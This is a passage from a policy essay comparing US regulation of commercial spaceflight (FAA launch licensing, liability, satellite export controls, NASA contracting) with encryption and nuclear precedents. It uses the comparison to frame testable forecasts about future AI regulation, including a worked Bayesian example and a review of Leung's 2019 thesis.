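Rockets are far easier to control than encryption software, which left officials nothing physical to seize once people could copy it over the internet. Rockets are huge, they take off from a few known sites, and nobody can launch one secretly. Private firms have needed a federal licence to launch them since the 1980s.

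The launch licence is one of several controls. A company that photographs the Earth from orbit needs a different licence, and export rules limit which foreigners can buy or launch its satellites. Federal agencies also buy so many launches that their contracts have shaped the industry at least as much as regulation has.

### What a launch licence covers

The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 put the Department of Transportation in charge of private launches, a role the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carries out on its behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), Congress told the department to promote the industry and to protect the public, property, national security and foreign policy. A company needs a licence to launch a rocket or bring a spacecraft back to Earth in the United States, and American companies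 also need one to do so abroad. Launches the government carries out for itself are exempt.

The safety review is the largest part of an application. FAA staff examine how the company manages safety and check its calculations of where debris could fall if the flight went wrong. In a policy review, the FAA asks the Defense and State Departments whether the launch would cause problems for national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations. It also reviews the payload, unless the government owns it or another agency, such as the Federal Communications Commission, already regulates it. Finally, the FAA studies the environmental effects and requires proof of insurance.

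The safety rules limit the expected number of people outside the operation whom a launch could kill or seriously injure. For each way the flight could fail, the company multiplies the probability of that failure by the average number of casualties it would cause. The total must not exceed 0.0001 casualties per launch. A rocket with a 10 per cent chance of failing can therefore get a licence if a failure would cause, on average, no more than 0.001 casualties. Separate limits protect individuals and aircraft. Companies meet the casualty limit mainly by launching over the sea or empty land and by fitting systems that end a flight that goes off course.

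The FAA does not check whether the rocket will work. In April 2023 it licensed the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever built, which broke up about four minutes after take-off. The FAA had made no mistake by its own standards, because it had never promised that the rocket would reach space. But it did not let SpaceX fly Starship again until November, after an investigation had produced a list of 63 corrective actions.

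The FAA treats airliners very differently from rockets. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model, the manufacturer must obtain a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design after years of analysis and test flights. The FAA must also approve the manufacturer's production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. For large airliners, the chance of a technical failure that would destroy the aircraft must be around one in a billion per flight hour, a standard that no rocket comes close to meeting. The manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But the FAA is still responsible for approving the aircraft itself, whereas a launch licence only gives permission to launch. Proposals for an "FAA for AI" could mean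 either system, and the two would place very different requirements on a developer.

The two systems differ most in how they protect people on board. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating the design or operation of spacecraft to protect passengers, on the grounds that a young industry needed time to learn what worked. The FAA can step in once a design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone, or has created a high risk of doing so. Operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent to the risk. The moratorium was supposed to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, and in 2024 it moved the date to 1 January 2028.

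After granting a licence, the FAA can inspect the company's sites, suspend or revoke the licence, and impose fines of up to $100,000 per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly breaking its licence terms during two launches in 2023. For a company of SpaceX's size, the threat of having to stop flying is much more serious than such a trivial fine.

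### Who pays if a rocket hits something

Under treaties of 1967 and 1972, a country is liable if a launch from its territory causes damage to other countries, even if a private firm owned the rocket. In 1988 Congress divided this risk between the government and the industry. For each licensed operation, the FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss", the greatest loss it can reasonably expect, and the company must have insurance or other funds to cover it. By law the FAA cannot require more than $500 million for claims by outsiders or $100 million for damage to government property. It must require less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price.

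If claims by outsiders exceed the required cover, the government may pay the rest, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. If a rocket with $500 million of required cover did $2 billion of damage to a foreign port, the insurers would pay the first $500 million, and Congress could vote to pay the other $1.5 billion. The company would be liable only for losses beyond the government's limit. The arrangement also subsidizes companies, because they pay no premium for the government's share.

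### Part 450 and the complaints about it

The FAA used to have separate regulations for different types of launch vehicle. The agency said its rules for expendable rockets were too detailed and had become obsolete, while those for reusable rockets were too vague. In 2018 President Donald Trump ordered it to produce a single, simpler set. The FAA issued the new rules in December 2020 as Part 450 of its space regulations and phased them in over five years. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that all launch and re-entry licensing now took place under Part 450.

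Part 450 mostly specifies results and lets companies propose how to achieve them. One licence can cover many launches of the same family of rockets from several sites, and a company can apply in stages. The industry had asked for this flexibility, but it has made applications harder to assess. An official can quickly check whether a company followed a prescribed procedure, but needs time and expertise to judge a new method. Scherer (2026) complains in *Policy Reforms to Launch U.S. Space Innovation*, a paper from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, that every licence has become a bespoke project, with applications growing by hundreds of pages and one company waiting three years.

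The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a licence application. That period starts only when the FAA accepts the application as complete enough, and the agency can pause it if information is missing. Before that, the company must complete a consultation that has no time limit. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, told Congress in 2024 that this stage was "an endless back-and-forth process" that had lasted years for some companies. FAA officials replied that the first applications involved new vehicles or were incomplete, and that reviews would get faster. They later pointed to New Glenn, a large rocket built by Blue Origin, which got its licence in 114 days.

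The Congressional Research Service found that by June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 and refused one. Six of the eight had taken no more than 180 days, so the FAA usually met its formal deadline. That is little evidence about the total wait, and the Service found no analysis of how long the consultations usually last. The office that issues the licences had only 158 staff in August 2024, about two-thirds of whom worked on licensing. In 2023 a SpaceX vice president had asked Congress to double the office's budget. A company has reason to want the office well staffed because it cannot fly without a licence.

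### Licences to photograph the Earth

Private firms that photograph the ground from orbit need a licence from the Commerce Department under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. Until then, governments had kept the sharpest satellite pictures to themselves. In 1994 President Clinton decided to let American companies sell high-resolution images, partly so they could establish themselves before foreign competitors did. In return, the government reserved a power known as "shutter control". When national security or foreign policy requires it, the Commerce Department can order a company to stop taking or distributing pictures of a particular area for a limited time.

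Shutter control applies to an existing service, whereas a launch licence mainly covers a single event or a series of them. As of 2020, the government had never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. This kept the pictures off the market as effectively as an order would have, and it avoided a lawsuit from news organisations. They had argued that shutter control was a prior restraint on speech, the same objection that Daniel Bernstein was making to the encryption rules.

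Foreign competition has gradually weakened these restrictions. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers, so the limit loosened as foreign satellites improved. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the same idea to the whole industry. A satellite operator now faces only the minimum legal conditions if customers can get comparable images from sources outside American control. The department reserves shutter control for satellites whose images have no equivalent, and it can add temporary conditions when a capability is entirely new. The government eventually based satellite imaging licences on foreign availability, which the encryption industry had spent years asking it to consider in export controls.

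### Satellites move off the Munitions List and back again

The government can tighten controls on a technology after it starts to loosen them, as it did with satellites. Encryption controls, by contrast, became looser with each major change after 1996. The State Department controlled satellite exports as military equipment from 1976 and began to share the task with the Commerce Department in 1992. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, Commerce took over exports of communications satellites without militarily sensitive features. Supporters of the change argued that the United States was the only country that treated such satellites as weapons. In 1996 Clinton gave Commerce control over exports of the remaining communications satellites, including those with sensitive features.

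The choice of department mattered because Commerce had less strict rules and accepted more security risk. American manufacturers often launched satellites on Chinese, Russian or Ukrainian rockets. The United States had first agreed to Chinese launches in 1988, when its own launch industry was struggling after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. But a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit has much in common with a ballistic missile, including engines, guidance and stage separation. American policy was therefore to let foreigners launch the satellites without learning anything that would improve their rockets.

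That policy failed after two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites crashed in 1995 and 1996. Hoffner (2020) describes the aftermath in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An insurance broker would not cover further launches without an explanation of the second failure, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. The committee included people from Loral, which had built the satellite lost in 1996, and Hughes, whose satellite was on the 1995 rocket, but nobody from the US government. The government later accused both American companies of helping China work out why its rockets had failed. Loral settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million.

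According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports*, the affair became public in April 1998, when *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. Press reports also cited a classified Pentagon finding that the help had benefited China's missile programme. That October, Congress passed a law returning control of communications satellite exports to the State Department, and the satellites returned to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999.

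The earlier move to Commerce probably did not cause the leak. Hoffner points out that the violations mainly concerned information about rockets, which a Commerce licence for a satellite did not cover. But GAO found that controls had been lax. It examined 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine that the two departments had licensed since 1989. In eight, Commerce had not required Pentagon monitors, a plan for protecting technology or explicit compliance with the safeguards agreed with the launching country. The Defense and State Departments had reviewed those licences and raised no objection. GAO found possible violations in 14 campaigns and blamed many of them on confusion about which agency was responsible for what. Putting a single department in charge was a reasonable remedy for that confusion, though Congress could also have chosen Commerce.

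### Did the 1999 reversal damage American industry?

The stricter rules applied to sales everywhere, including to allies. A manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or to arrange insurance in London. European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts that would bring them under the arms-traffic rules, and American manufacturers blamed the 1999 law for a collapse in their market share. The Space Review's essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006), Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) and a Breaking Defense commentary all give figures, as does a 2007 study by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department that Hoffner discusses.

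| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% by 2006 |
| Air Force and Commerce study | Satellite manufacturing | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Via Satellite, from industry figures | Satellite manufacturing | 61% in 2000 | 41% in 2005 |
| Breaking Defense, citing CSIS | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |

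Estimates of lost sales vary just as much. The Space Review puts them at $2.5 billion to $6 billion between 1999 and 2006. The Air Force and Commerce study, which surveyed companies, found $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue. An industry association quoted by Breaking Defense claimed $21 billion in lost satellite revenue over a decade.

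Hoffner argues that these comparisons end too early. By 2009 the American share of satellite manufacturing was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013, with satellites still on the Munitions List, it reached 69 per cent. He also objects to the starting point, because many satellites counted in 1996–98 had been ordered while the State Department was in charge. The industry records revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. The worst of the decline also followed the collapse of the telecommunications boom, when the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005. By 2013 its manufacturer's successor had abandoned the line, and a State Department investigation found that the best-selling model had always contained American parts.

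The 69 per cent share might have been higher without the controls, and lost orders are more direct evidence of damage. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American controls since 1999 and had ordered more than six from Europe and Israel. Arabsat, owned by Arab governments, switched from Lockheed Martin to a European manufacturer mainly because it feared delays over export approval, and Telesat Canada gave a contract to the same manufacturer after tiring of the paperwork. American companies therefore lost some orders because of the controls, particularly from China, but the evidence does not show that the controls caused most of the fall in market share.

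The controls largely achieved their narrower purpose of keeping American satellites off Chinese rockets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the dispute, the last presidential waiver for such an export came in 1998, for another Loral satellite. But the controls also led China to put more effort into building its own communications satellites, which it then sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

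### The partial release of 2014

Defence secretary Robert Gates began a broad review of export controls in 2009, which led Congress to let the president return satellites to Commerce Department control. The Congressional Research Service had described an earlier Congress closely watching each export to China. Congress was still concerned, so the new law required that the ban on sales to China and several other countries remain. SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported in May 2014 that the resulting rules moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts to the Commerce controls. The change for satellites took effect that November.

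Officials kept the arms embargo by creating a special category within the Commerce controls. Companies could sell more easily to allies, but no American satellite part could go to China, even inside a foreign satellite. Hoffner thinks this condition made the reform politically possible. Falling military space budgets also gave the government a reason to help manufacturers find other customers.

Anyone who expected the loosening of 1992 and 1996 to continue would have been wrong within three years. The nature of the harm partly explains the contrast with encryption. Officials had warned for years that criminals and terrorists would use encryption, but they could not name an American company that had used it to help a rival's missile programme, as they could with satellites. Because Congress had put satellites back on the Munitions List by statute, the executive branch could not remove them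 by rewriting its own regulations, and changing the law took fourteen years.

Reform has been slow since then. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026), by a former White House space official, describes a review that began in 2019, stalled, and resumed in 2023. The State and Commerce Departments published draft rules in 2024, but the industry complained that the State Department's draft set limits on American products, such as radar imaging, without considering what foreign companies already sold. In August 2026 Trump gave the two departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update the controls.

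### The government as customer

In the past, NASA usually paid a contractor's costs plus a fee to build a rocket to the agency's specifications, and owned the result. In 2006, for carrying cargo to the International Space Station, it instead offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones under the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme. The companies designed and owned their vehicles, had to find additional money themselves, and could sell the service to anyone.

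SpaceX, a four-year-old company that had not yet reached orbit, won one of the first two agreements. Rocketplane Kistler won the other, but NASA ended that agreement in 2007 after the company failed to raise enough private money, and chose Orbital Sciences as its replacement. In December 2008, before either SpaceX or Orbital had delivered any cargo, NASA ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy at the time. Its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, and in 2020 a later version began carrying astronauts.

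NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost about $4 billion. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because NASA's figure came from a cost model and SpaceX reported its own, but even a large error would leave a big saving. The government had created a private supplier by promising to buy from it, without owning the technology.

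Congress had supported this approach since 1998, when it told agencies to buy launches from American companies whenever they reasonably could. By 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, US government satellites brought in 22 per cent of worldwide launch revenue, and those of all governments together brought in 53 per cent. Demand for the largest rockets comes mostly from governments. The military uses commercial rockets to launch its spy satellites.

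The government is a large enough customer to get what it wants from firms without issuing a regulation, but it now depends heavily on one supplier, SpaceX, which could not easily do without the government's business either. Via Satellite's *White House Targets Support for 1,000 Launches Per Year by 2030* (2026) reports that SpaceX carried out 85 per cent of the 193 orbital launches in the United States in 2025. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, SpaceX's head, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

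### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Despite that quarrel, Trump signed an executive order in August 2025 to ease the rules for launch companies. The White House's *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025) told the Transportation Department to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews for launches as far as the law allowed. The department also had to reconsider Part 450, including which requirements to drop for rockets that can destroy themselves or shut down if they go off course.

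The order also addressed a gap in licensing. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but no American agency clearly covers some newer activities, such as servicing satellites in orbit. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise these missions individually, with a deadline for each decision. Even an administration committed to deregulation thus planned to create a federal authorisation process for new activities, because companies had no clear way to get permission.

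Most of the changes to launch licensing came in 2026. In July the FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) announced a proposal to waive environmental requirements for licences. The proposal covers specified requirements in 13 federal laws, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). Environmental groups objected strongly. In October the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* set out proposals to accept electronic applications, combine three safety analyses into one and give companies more ways to demonstrate safety.

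In November the US Department of Transportation proposed three more rules, on when a company must abort a flight and how it should assess the danger from re-entering spacecraft. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* also announced one final rule, which made only minor technical corrections, and promised a major overhaul in 2027. Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* for Axios, reported that the department was due to propose two further changes on 7 December. One would drop some ground-safety requirements at commercial sites on government land where the company uses safety services that the FAA has already approved. The other would limit the assessment of harm from debris to the general public, leaving out the launch company's own staff.

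These proposals would keep the launch licence and the limit on risk to the public, but are meant to let the FAA handle many more launches. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which Trump signed in August, calls for US launch sites to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. Novelly reports a further goal of 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035. The FAA's limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties applies to each launch, with no annual cap. If every launch used its full allowance, 1,000 launches a year would cause one casualty every ten years on average, and 10,000 would cause one every year. Most launches are much safer than the limit, but the FAA set it for an industry with a few dozen flights a year, and the total risk it permits grows with the number of launches.

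The August policy also strengthens the government's role as a customer. It directs agencies to prefer commercial launches, to avoid competing with private companies unless safety or security requires it, and to put nearly all government payloads on rockets made in the United States. Agencies must also keep more than one way of reaching orbit wherever practicable. That may be difficult because SpaceX expects to retire the Falcon rockets used for most American launches, and Quilty Space, a market research firm that Novelly cites, forecasts a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030.

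## What would each precedent have led one to expect of AI?

Almost any new AI rule will resemble something in the history of encryption or rockets, so the claim that Washington will treat AI "like" either one is too vague to test. To test the precedents, a forecaster has to turn each one into predictions that others can check by a set date. The simplest way is to answer the same factual questions for each precedent, such as who owns the leading systems and whether a company needs permission to release one.

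Applying the answers to AI requires matching their terms to AI equivalents. Building a reactor or a rocket corresponds to training a frontier model. The hardware is advanced chips and the machines that make them, while software and know-how include code, model weights and technical advice. Release means offering a hosted model to customers or publishing an open-weight one. A rocket launch corresponds best to release, because outsiders usually first face danger from a model when it is released. Someone who thought a model could do serious harm while still in the laboratory would compare the launch with training instead, and would expect the government to license training too.

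| What to observe | Nuclear | Encryption | Commercial space | Ordinary industry | Do the last three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the leading systems | Government | Private firms | Private firms | Private firms | Yes |
| Research secret by law | Yes, from the moment it exists | No, but some voluntary review | No | No | Yes |
| Permission to build | Yes, and the government owns the large plants | No | No | No | Yes |
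| Export licences on hardware | Yes, with a ban on the key materials | Yes, later mostly lifted | Yes, with a lasting ban on sales to rivals | Yes, for sensitive countries and buyers | Yes, at first |
| Export licences on software and know-how | No sharing abroad | Yes, even for published code, until the government gives way | Yes, including technical help to foreigners | Only for sensitive unpublished information | No |
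| Permission before release | Yes, and rarely available | None at home | Yes, for each launch or series | None | No |
| Government as customer | Owner and main user | Minor | Large enough to shape the industry | One of many | No |
| Direction of change | Monopoly, then licensing | Looser | Back and forth, tighter after a leak | No steady trend | No |

Evidence on the first four rows can count against the nuclear precedent, but it can't show which of the alternatives is right. For example, if private firms still own the leading models in December 2026, that would support the encryption precedent no more than the satellite one.

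The other four rows can distinguish between them. A requirement to get permission before release would be evidence for the commercial space precedent, as would government orders large enough to shape the industry. For software and know-how, the clearest test is how the government treats something a company has already published, such as an open-weight model. The baseline would lead one to expect the government to leave it alone, whereas the encryption precedent would lead one to expect the government to try to control it and then retreat.

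The nuclear column follows the 1946 law, in which Congress was much stricter about plants and materials than about research. Nobody could make, transfer or acquire a plant for producing fissionable material without a licence, but scientists did not need one for research. Congress banned exports of the material and forbade Americans to take any part in producing it abroad. It also barred the exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared that effective international safeguards existed. Inventors had to report any invention useful for producing the material or for atomic weapons, in most cases within sixty days.

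A close copy of the 1946 law for AI would put the largest training centres and the weights of frontier models under government ownership, with companies running the centres under contract. University groups could still train small models, much as the law let private owners keep research facilities too small to make a bomb. The nuclear precedent therefore fails if private firms own the most capable systems, but not merely because some private AI research continues. Even then, it has failed only so far, because Congress acted a year after Hiroshima and a defender of the precedent can reply that AI has not yet caused a comparable event.

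The last row also needs care. Nuclear and encryption policy both eventually loosened, so looser rules for AI would not by themselves favour encryption as the precedent. The two differed in where policy started and how much control remained. When Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, it specified that the new law did not reduce the government's power to regulate the material or control its export, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs law.

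### What counts as ordinary treatment?

The ordinary-industry baseline guards against crediting a precedent with something that would have happened anyway. The United States restricts exports of many products that nobody compares with the atomic bomb, such as advanced lasers and machine tools. It does so under general rules, several of which Cremean (2026) groups as "catch-all" rules. End-use and end-user controls can require a licence for a product that would not normally need one, because of what the buyer will do with it or who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Cremean also includes deemed exports, and adds the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology.

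The government also has general powers beyond export controls. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed existing laws that officials might use on frontier models. Those it considers most promising include the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry to meet national needs, and the law on economic emergencies, which lets the president block dealings with foreigners. They also include conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's power to protect consumers. The Institute considers the Atomic Energy Act less promising.

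If officials use one of these general laws on an AI company, that is weak evidence for any special precedent. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act to get ventilators and baby formula, so an order under it would do little to show that the government is treating AI like the Manhattan Project. The baseline is wrong if the government writes rules for AI that have no counterpart for other products with military uses. Encryption received this kind of special treatment in 1996, when President Clinton suspended the usual rules on foreign availability for it.

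The baseline is also the easiest hypothesis to stretch. New medicines need federal approval before sale, so a defender of the baseline could call compulsory approval of AI models ordinary too. To prevent this, the comparison has to be limited to products such as lasers, machine tools and general-purpose chips, which companies can sell in the United States without government approval.

### How much should one observation count?

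A new rule can fit two precedents but fit one of them better. The usual way to measure this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Congress requires a federal licence before a company can release a frontier model. A forecaster might give such a law a 60 per cent chance if AI follows the commercial space precedent and a 10 per cent chance if it follows the encryption precedent (all probabilities here are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. If the forecaster previously thought AI equally likely to follow either precedent, the odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of commercial space, a probability of about 86 per cent.

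If the deadline passes without such a law, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and the probability of commercial space falls from 50 to about 31 per cent. The change is smaller because the absence of a law was fairly likely under either precedent. Where two precedents make an observation equally likely, as with private ownership, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Multiplying the ratios of related events as if they were independent gives the wrong result. Suppose Congress passes a licensing law that also makes developers insure against harm to outsiders, as launch companies must, and a federal office then opens to issue the licences. Neither the office nor the insurance requirement could exist without the law.

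| Observation (all probabilities invented) | Chance under commercial space | Chance under encryption | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires a licence before release | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| A federal office opens to issue licences | 57% | 9.5% | 6 | 95% ÷ 95% = 1 |
| Developers must insure against harm to outsiders | 30% | 2.5% | 12 | 50% ÷ 25% = 2 |

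Multiplying the ratios in the fourth column gives odds of 432 to 1, which is close to certainty. But once Congress had passed the law, an office was almost sure to open whichever precedent was right, so its opening adds nothing. The insurance requirement adds something, because it is a typical feature of launch licences. The correct method is to ask how likely each new event was given the events already counted. For two events A and B and a hypothesis H, this means:

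P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

The ratios in the last column therefore give 6 × 1 × 2 = 12, or a probability of about 92 per cent.

Events in AI policy are often related. An export rule, its later amendments and the first fine for breaking it all follow from one decision. Quite different rules may also share a cause, such as rivalry with China. A forecaster who treated each event as independent evidence would become almost certain of whichever precedent happened to fit the original decision.

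This kind of arithmetic is contentious among scholars of history and politics because nobody knows the true probabilities. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give step-by-step guidelines for using it to judge explanations of a single case, and demonstrate it on Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites. They accept that there is no unambiguous way to set the numbers, but think the method is still useful for training intuition and for finding exactly where two scholars disagree. In the licensing example, someone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which number was wrong, perhaps arguing that a law of that kind was quite likely under the encryption precedent too.

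The method also requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, but the precedents can be combined. For example, the government could license AI releases as it licenses launches, while freeing AI exports as it freed encryption exports. Treating each column of the first table as a complete forecast makes the hypotheses mutually exclusive, but a combination like this one then needs its own column and probabilities.

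Some evidence suggests that comparing cases systematically improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who gave only their opinion were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When experts listed similar cases, rated how similar they were and matched their outcomes to the possible decisions, 46 per cent of the forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may simply have known more. The results support using several precedents, but more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong.

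### A forecast from 2019

Anyone who fills in a table of predictions in 2026 already knows much of what happened, and may unintentionally bias the answers. Forecasts made before the events avoid this problem. The most detailed is Leung's (2019) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which argued that governments, firms and researchers struggle in a regular pattern over what she calls "strategic general purpose technologies", and used that pattern to predict the politics of AI. Such technologies have uses across the economy, substantially affect national security and could create vast wealth.

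Leung's model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks, while firms want profit. Researchers, defined as people at universities and non-profit institutions, want to pursue their research. These goals stay much the same, but the actors' power changes as money and the ability to innovate move between them. It also changes as public concern and the law, which only the state can change, come to matter more.

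The technology then passes through three phases. In "emergence and promise", the state pays for early research because private investors find it too uncertain. In "commercialisation and proliferation", firms see a market, take over most of the funding and innovation, sell around the world and interest the armed forces. In "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate and the state tries to regain influence, typically after a prominent failure or misuse has frightened the public. By then the state depends on the firms for technology it can't develop itself, but also wants to stop them from spreading it to adversaries. Researchers have less influence because they now depend on companies for money.

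To find comparable cases, Leung rated seven technologies on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use. Biotechnology and cryptography scored high on all three, and aerospace scored high on the first two and moderate on breadth. She studied those three in the United States, which led the world in many important technologies for much of the twentieth century and where the industries had had time to mature. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), she said she was particularly interested in how powerful countries and firms had competed over such technologies, because competition encourages them to take greater risks.

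Nuclear technology narrowly missed selection as a case in Leung's thesis because she rated it low on breadth of use, though high on economic value and security. That is a sensible reason to leave it out, but it means she never tested whether nuclear history fits her model worse than the cases she chose. Her thesis is therefore no evidence that encryption or space is a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons. She also left out microprocessors, which she rated low on security. They would have been a good test of the ordinary-industry baseline, and the low rating looks odd now that AI chips are a main target of American export controls.

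### Where the cases departed from the model

Leung expected seven relationships between the actors to strengthen or weaken as each technology matured. The table compares those expectations with what she found.

| Relationship | Model | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State depends on firms' technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State stops firms spreading technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
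| Firms face public anger for selling to the state | Stronger | Not relevant | Not relevant | Stronger |
| State supports research | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| State stops researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Stronger |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Not relevant |

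The model did best on money and security, and worst on public opinion and ethics. Leung attributes most of the failures to three factors she had left out. The first was whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project. The state worried about security from the start in aerospace and cryptography, but only later in biotechnology. The second was how much the industry depended on government orders. Aerospace fitted the model worst because its firms could rarely survive without them, whereas the government provided only a small share of revenue in cryptography and biotechnology. The third was how much companies had to fear from public criticism. Apple and Google publicly resisted the government's demands over encryption, while less visible companies quietly cooperated.

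The model's good fit on the other points is weaker evidence for it because Leung revised the model somewhat while studying the cases. Some of her ratings are also debatable. For example, she says the law increasingly constrained cryptography firms, but concludes that they apparently won the fight over export controls and limited the government's access to encrypted data. Both can be true if her rating of legal constraint measures the state's willingness to intervene, which did increase. But for predicting what rules AI companies will face, whether controls last matters more than how willing the state is to impose them.

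### What Leung predicted for AI

In 2019 Leung placed AI in the commercialisation phase and classed it as civilian in origin. She deliberately kept her predictions conservative by extending past trends instead of trying to foresee exceptional events. She singled out three predictions that went against common opinion at the time.

Leung expected the state to restrict AI firms and researchers, particularly through export controls, even though many commentators thought the big technology companies were too powerful to regulate. The Commerce Department had already given notice in November 2018 that it might control "emerging technologies", and its longest list of examples was for AI. Leung thought that controls on software would have limited effect, as they had with encryption, and would anger both companies and scientists.

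Leung also predicted that AI firms would split over military work, and that less visible companies and traditional defence contractors would take it on willingly. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Many people took this as a sign that Silicon Valley would refuse military work, but Leung noted that Anduril, a young defence company, had since begun working on Maven.

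Finally, Leung predicted that researchers would lose influence, despite their success at Google. Amazon had continued to sell facial recognition to government customers over its employees' objections, and Microsoft had kept its contracts with the immigration authorities. She also expected the government to restrict researchers' movements and publications, through visas, deemed-export rules or voluntary review of papers before publication. This prediction rests on a weaker comparison than the others. Her model defines researchers as people outside companies, but her evidence about AI comes largely from company employees, who can threaten to take their scarce skills elsewhere.

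Leung gave no dates or probabilities, so her predictions are hard to score. Her prediction about export controls is the most specific, but it does little to distinguish between the precedents, because encryption, commercial space and the baseline all imply some export licences. Her expectation that the state would intervene more over time is more useful, because it conflicts with the gradual loosening that the encryption precedent implies. She did not predict that developers would need permission to release a model, the point on which commercial space differs most from encryption.

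She also described three ways AI might be an exception. Firms might become more powerful than any before them, rivalry with China might let the government direct the industry far more successfully than she expected, or researchers might become an organised political force. Each would excuse at least one failed prediction. It is reasonable to allow for these possibilities, but if one of them happens, the prediction it contradicts should still count as wrong.

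A month after finishing the thesis, Leung argued against the policy she had predicted. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), she, Fischer and Dafoe warned that controls would hurt American companies and drive away foreign researchers, who made up more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States.

Some of the historical evidence in the article was weak. The article attributed a fall in the American share of the satellite components market, from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, partly to the return of satellites to the Munitions List, but that happened only in March 1999.

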